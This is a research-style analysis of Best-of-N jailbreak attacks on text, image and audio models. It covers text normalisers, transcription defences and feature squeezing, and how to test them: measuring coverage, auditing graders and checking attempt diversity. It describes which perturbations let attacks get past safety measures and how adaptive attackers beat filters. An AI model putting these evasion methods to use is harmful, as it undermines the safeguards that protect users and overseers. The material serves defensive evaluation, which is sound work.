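The defence in the last row protected 94 of the 100 requests, but it seems to require only one extra attempt from the attacker because the median leaves out every request that the attack never broke. A fair measure of the attacker's effort has to include those requests. Over all 100, the median for that row would be more than 100 attempts.

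### A procedure for testing a normaliser

These findings suggest the following test:

1. Give the normaliser's code to people who will try to defeat it. Ask them for attacks that reword, translate, restructure or add context, as well as attacks that misspell.
2. Store the prompts from every attack, run them through the normaliser, and report the collapse rate along with the number of prompts.
3. Run each attack on the whole system with and without the normaliser, using the same requests and the same number of attempts.
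4. Check that the attempts really differ from one another.
5. Report the per-attempt success rate and the coverage at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100.
6. Have people check the grader's decisions separately for each attack and each defence.

The collapse rate is easy to measure and can immediately reveal that a normaliser isn't merging the prompts it was built for, but it can't establish that a defence is safe. The fixed-format attack sends one prompt per request, so there is one distinct prompt before and after normalisation, and the collapse rate is 0% by definition. A defender has to look at coverage to see that this attack works.

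### Attempts that are not really attempts

Zhang and colleagues added the fourth check after finding that some of their own results were invalid. While preparing a larger experiment, they counted the distinct prompts in the fixed-format attack for the first time and found only one for each request. The target model was running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so nothing varied except small effects of batching on the server. Each stored answer was genuine and looked normal, so nobody had noticed the problem.

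An audit of 95 stored sets of results found the fault in 6 of the 18 sets from that round and in similar sets from three earlier rounds. The success rates for single attempts were still valid, but the coverage figures did not measure what a repeat attacker could achieve. The team set the target model's temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran all the experiments.

They now recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts and reporting the median. In their main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 after the repair. A low value needs an explanation, but it doesn't always mean a fault. A gate that always sends the same refusal will produce one, and so will a service that deliberately returns stored answers. Counting distinct prompts as well helps distinguish these cases.

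### Counting successes at several budgets

A single number of attempts can put two defences in the wrong order. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE looks much better than the normaliser with WildGuard if the attacker can try the fixed format once, but worse if the attacker can try it 100 times:

| Attempts | Coverage with SAGE | Coverage with normaliser and WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 52.9% |
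| 100 | 67.0% | 58.0% |

A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each row. The exact subset estimator, which Zhang and colleagues used for coverage, works for any N up to the number of stored answers, M. If 4 of 100 answers to a request are harmful, the estimator gives 34.8% for N = 10. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the answers arrived, and it is correct on average for independent attempts. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − k/M)^N, where k is the number of harmful answers, is too low on average. With one harmful answer in 100, it gives 63% at N = 100, although the attacker succeeded within those 100 attempts.

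The estimator can't give results for more than M attempts, and it is least reliable when N equals M, because one harmful answer then counts as a complete breach. On Gemma-2-9B, only about 22 of 10,000 attempts got past SAGE with the fixed format. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the run with a different seed, the per-attempt success rate hardly changed (0.22% and 0.20%), but the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8. Storing more attempts than the largest reported N reduces this problem. With 1,000 stored answers, a request with a single harmful answer scores only 10% at N = 100. *Escaping Alignment* applied the same estimator to 10,000 stored answers per request.

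Error bars for coverage also need care. Zhang and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the stored results. Resampling can remove a request's only success but can't add one to a request that had none, so the intervals tend to be too low. In a simulation with a true coverage of 63.4%, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 4% of the time. The team therefore relies mainly on the lower ends of these intervals, as cautious estimates.

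### Auditing the grader

Repeated sampling makes a grader's mistakes more serious. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The attack will seem to succeed on about 10% of requests after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and nearly all of them after 10,000. The original Best-of-N study guarded against this by having people read every flagged answer, but many later studies rely on the grader alone.

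Zhang and colleagues had gpt-5-mini and the classifier WildGuard grade the same 310,000 answers. The two agreed on 87.6% of them, but they would often have agreed by chance because both labelled most answers harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, had a median of only 0.41 across the 31 combinations of model, attack and defence.

Changing the grader can make a defence look better or worse. The effect on coverage was largest for misspelling against SemanticSmooth on Gemma-2-9B, where WildGuard counted 58 more broken requests than gpt-5-mini. Coverage differed by at least five points in 17 of the 31 combinations, and WildGuard gave the higher figure in 16 of them. The exception was the fixed format against SAGE on Qwen2.5-7B, where WildGuard counted 12 broken requests and gpt-5-mini counted 22.

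*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated graders with human labels on 6,642 answers that one grader had already flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the scores make the intended reading clear.) Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. They would probably do better on a full set, which would include plain refusals that any grader can recognise, but the flagged answers determine whether an attack counts as a success.

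In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the rates were multiplied by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, one flagged answer is weak evidence, while ten would include at least one harmful answer about 90% of the time if the grader's mistakes were independent. They may not be, since a grader can make the same mistake about every answer to a request.

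Tests need human checks even when they use many automated graders. On some requests, the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a grader's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model used and the wording of its instructions, so a test report should give both.

People should also check answers that the grader passed as harmless. The human check in *Escaping Alignment* rejected most of the lenient grader's flags but upheld 79% of a stricter grader's. It also found that 3% of the answers both graders had passed were harmful (interval 1% to 9%). The strict grader flagged only 0.3% of all answers, so if the 3% rate held across the whole experiment, the graders would have missed far more harmful answers than the strict one caught.

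Some grading failures are purely technical. The HarmBench grading software that Zhang and colleagues used counts an answer as safe if the call to the grading model fails, so if the grader's account runs out of credit halfway through a test, the defence will seem to become much stronger. The team therefore accepts a set of results only if all 10,000 answers were graded and all the grader's replies were readable.

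## Images and audio

A text normaliser can correct "expkain" because its dictionary contains "explain" and no other word nearly as close. Images and audio have no such dictionary. A recording played 3% too fast can't be matched to a correct version in the same way, because every speed between it and the original is just as valid.

A normaliser can still round properties such as playback speed. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, it sets recordings at 0.96 and 1.04 times normal speed both to 1.0. But it sets recordings at 1.04 and 1.06 to 1.0 and 1.1, although hardly anyone could hear the difference. Every rounding rule has boundaries like this unless it turns all inputs into the same output, because an attacker can get from any recording to any other through a series of tiny changes, and the output has to change somewhere along the way. Rounding more properties adds more boundaries. If a rule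 rounds six properties and an attacker shifts each by a tenth of a rounding step, the recording gets a new normal form about 47% of the time.

### What the attack varies

For the image version of Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues drew each request as text in a picture and told the model to follow the instructions in the image. They varied the picture's dimensions, the text's font, size, thickness, colour and position, and the coloured blocks in the background, but kept the words correctly spelled. For the audio version, people read the requests aloud, and the team altered each recording's speed, pitch and volume, and the loudness of added speech, noise and music.

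The table shows coverage in these 2024 tests after up to 7,200 attempts at each request.

| Target model | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 71% |
| DiVA | – | 87% |

(The speech figure for GPT-4o is for the Realtime API, OpenAI's service for live voice conversations. The paper's introduction gives 72% and its results section 71%.)

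Image attacks worked less well than text attacks, which reached a success rate of 87% on GPT-4o with the same number of attempts. In the audio tests, no single alteration raised the success rate by more than about five percentage points. The attack needed combinations of alterations and many attempts.

### Rounding sound and pictures

If a defender could measure all six audio properties exactly and divided the range of each into ten levels, 10^6 (one million) combinations would remain. With three levels, there would be 3^6 = 729.

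As with misspelled text, an attacker tries some combinations far more often than others. Hughes and colleagues drew each property from a bell curve centred on the middle of its range, with a standard deviation of an eighth of the range, so extreme values were rare. The next table is calculated from those settings, with levels of equal width on the attack's own scale.

| Levels per property | Possible combinations | Effective number of forms | Distinct forms in 100 draws |
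|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | about 8,900 | 99 |
| 3 | 729 | about 10 | 39 |

Rounding each setting to ten levels would barely hinder the attacker. Three levels would work much better, reducing even 7,200 draws to about 300 distinct forms, but this assumes the defender knows the six settings. The defender receives only a sound wave, so to round the speed, a normaliser would have to estimate from the recording alone how fast an unfamiliar person normally talks.

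Three levels would also make some speech hard to understand. The middle level would cover speeds from about 0.7 to 1.4 times normal, and anything faster would come out at roughly double speed. The outer pitch levels would be more than an octave from the speaker's own voice. The attack's success fell almost to zero when recordings played at more than three times normal speed, probably because the models could no longer recognise the words. A defence that distorted speech that much would also prevent the models from understanding ordinary users.

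Setting each property to one standard value would make more sense. This is easy for volume but much harder for background sound, because the normaliser has to separate it from the voice, and what the separation leaves behind will vary between recordings.

A defender can round the colours in an image. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and reduce each value to i bits by multiplying it by 2^i − 1 and rounding to a whole number. With i = 1, every value becomes 0 or 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, 127 then turns black and 128 turns white, so an invisible difference becomes the largest possible one. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge an attacker's change in this way.

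Rounding colours doesn't remove variation in the text's font or position. Moving the text one pixel to the left changes the picture without changing its colours. Even the smallest pictures in the Best-of-N attack, which are 240 pixels square, have about 14,600 possible starting points for the text, though a long request won't fit at every one.

A normaliser that lowered the resolution of every clear picture would merge some of these small shifts, but it could also make a model easier to jailbreak. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, turned 770 harmful role-play prompts into pictures at nine resolutions. At the lowest, the models couldn't read the text. At the highest, they complied about as often as they did with typed text. In between, they could still read most of the words but refused less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the typed prompts,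 but it complied with 42.9% of the pictures at the resolution where it was most vulnerable, and it read 92% of the characters correctly at that resolution.

### Do speech models already filter their input?

At temperature 0, Best-of-N's success fell more with speech than with text or images. Hughes and colleagues suggest that heavy filtering of the sound before it reaches the language model might weaken the effect of the alterations, leaving the attack more dependent on random sampling. If so, speech models already contain something like a normaliser.

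There is little evidence for this. According to the paper's appendix, open speech models typically reduce sound to 80 frequency bands, measured 100 times a second, which discards some detail. The researchers also infer from GPT-4o's behaviour that it uses voice activity detection, which picks out speech and ignores other sounds. But OpenAI had not disclosed the design, and the researchers didn't test the attack with and without a filter. Their temperature test also allowed only 1,200 attempts per request for speech, compared with 10,000 for text, which could explain part of the difference.

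Another of their results suggests that little filtering takes place, at least in Gemini 1.5 Flash. The software that changed the speed gave slightly different output each time, so when the researchers reapplied a successful set of alterations, the new file sounded the same as the old one but more than half of its sample values had changed slightly. The original files drew a harmful answer on 14.6% of repeat attempts and the remade files on 9.7%. A filter that removed inaudible differences should have made these rates about equal.

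### Transcription as a normaliser

Transcription is the closest equivalent to a dictionary for audio and images. A program converts the speech or pictured text into plain text, and the target model receives only that text. A perfect transcriber would turn all 7,200 versions of a request into the same sentence, because neither attack changes the words. The attacker could then only resend the plain request, which usually works far less often.

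Real transcribers make mistakes, and the mistakes can change with every new version of the input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread 8% of the characters in the degraded pictures described above, more than the 6% that Best-of-N changes with its ASCII noise. If such errors were independent, only about 2% of copies of a 47-character request would be transcribed perfectly. PaddleOCR, a separate text recogniser, did worse on degraded pictures, reading only 68% of characters correctly. Models read clear pictures almost perfectly, so the size of the problem depends on how much an attacker can degrade the image before the request becomes useless. A defender could add a spelling corrector after the transcriber, but it would have the same weaknesses as with typed text.

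In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested transcription directly. They put Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in front of the open-weight model Qwen2-Audio and ran three collections of audio jailbreaks. The table shows the share of answers that LlamaGuard-3-8B rated unsafe.

| Collection | No defence | Whisper first |
|---|---|---|
| AJailBench | 12.55% | 12.15% |
| JALMBench (two subsets) | 16.70% | 31.09% |
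| SACRED-Bench (conversations between several speakers) | 42.45% | 3.17% |

Transcription almost eliminated one kind of attack but nearly doubled the success of another. The paper doesn't explain the increase, but Whisper may have given the model clear text in place of speech it had processed poorly, much as Zhang and colleagues' normaliser may have made misspelled requests easier to understand. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The tests did not cover repeated sampling or attackers who had adapted to the defence.

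A model can also transcribe the picture itself. Song and colleagues told models to write out the text in a picture, judge whether it was harmful, and only then respond. On Qwen3-VL, this cut the success rate of attacks with degraded pictures from about 67% to 4%. It caused no refusals on 300 harmless questions about documents, but roughly doubled the length of the output. The model still processes the picture when it answers, so the variation remains and could help an attacker who retries.

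A model that receives only a transcript of audio is less useful to ordinary users. It can't tell a language learner whether they pronounced "thorough" correctly, or a birdwatcher which bird is singing. It may also miss sarcasm or distress in a speaker's voice.

A transcript can also leave out what makes a recording dangerous. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, give examples such as gunfire, screams, a child's voice and imitations of public figures. Their guard checks the sound and a Whisper transcript in parallel. They trained the transcript checker on text converted to speech and back so that it would learn to handle recognition errors. A service could block any recording that either check flags and send the model only the transcripts of the rest. An attacker who altered the sound could then get past the transcript check only if the alteration also changed the transcript.

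In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of Best-of-N attack on ten open-weight audio models, making 20 attempts at each of 100 requests. One altered the sound wave, for example its pitch or background noise. The other changed how a synthetic voice spoke, choosing from ten languages, three accents, seven emotions, three ages, two genders and three speaking rates. The table shows the average share of requests on which each attack succeeded, along with the share of harmless requests that the models refused when not under attack.

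| Defence | Altered sound wave | Altered voice and language | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield, a guard based on Whisper | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive system prompt | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The voice settings produced the stronger attack, although they have only 3,780 combinations, far fewer than the possible variations in the sound wave. A perfect transcriber would reduce these combinations to ten texts, one for each language, but 20 attempts would still include about nine of those texts, so the defender would need to translate as well as transcribe. These averages don't separate the effect of translation from that of accent or emotion, so they don't show how effective the attack would be after transcription alone.

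Feng and colleagues did not test any closed commercial models. Nobody appears to have published a test that runs hundreds or thousands of Best-of-N attempts against any model whose input first passes through a transcriber.

### Feature squeezing and the attackers who adapted to it

Researchers used rounding to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples years before chat models could read images. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Feature squeezing combined the colour rounding described above with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from its neighbourhood. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few. A detector then compared the classifier's outputs for the original and squeezed images, and flagged the image if they differed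 too much.

In the first tests, on stored attacks, the detector was right 99.74% of the time, and squeezing alone prevented between 84% and 100% of the mislabellings. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports these figures and then defeats the method. Its attacker looked for changes that still fooled the classifier after each kind of squeezing, then used them to build images that the classifier labelled the same way with and without squeezing, so the detector missed them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that Xu and colleagues had acknowledged that squeezing alone was unreliable and might fail against an attacker who knew the filters. Nasr and colleagues later found the same pattern in defences for language models.

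Feature squeezing might hold up better against Best-of-N than against the attackers who beat it, because they designed their changes around the filters, whereas Best-of-N makes random changes and doesn't adjust them after failed attempts. But a transcriber is also a neural network, and attackers can target it directly. Feng and colleagues survey attacks that include short sounds designed to manipulate Whisper. OpenAI has released Whisper's weights, so an attacker could develop such a sound in private before sending anything to a service that uses Whisper.
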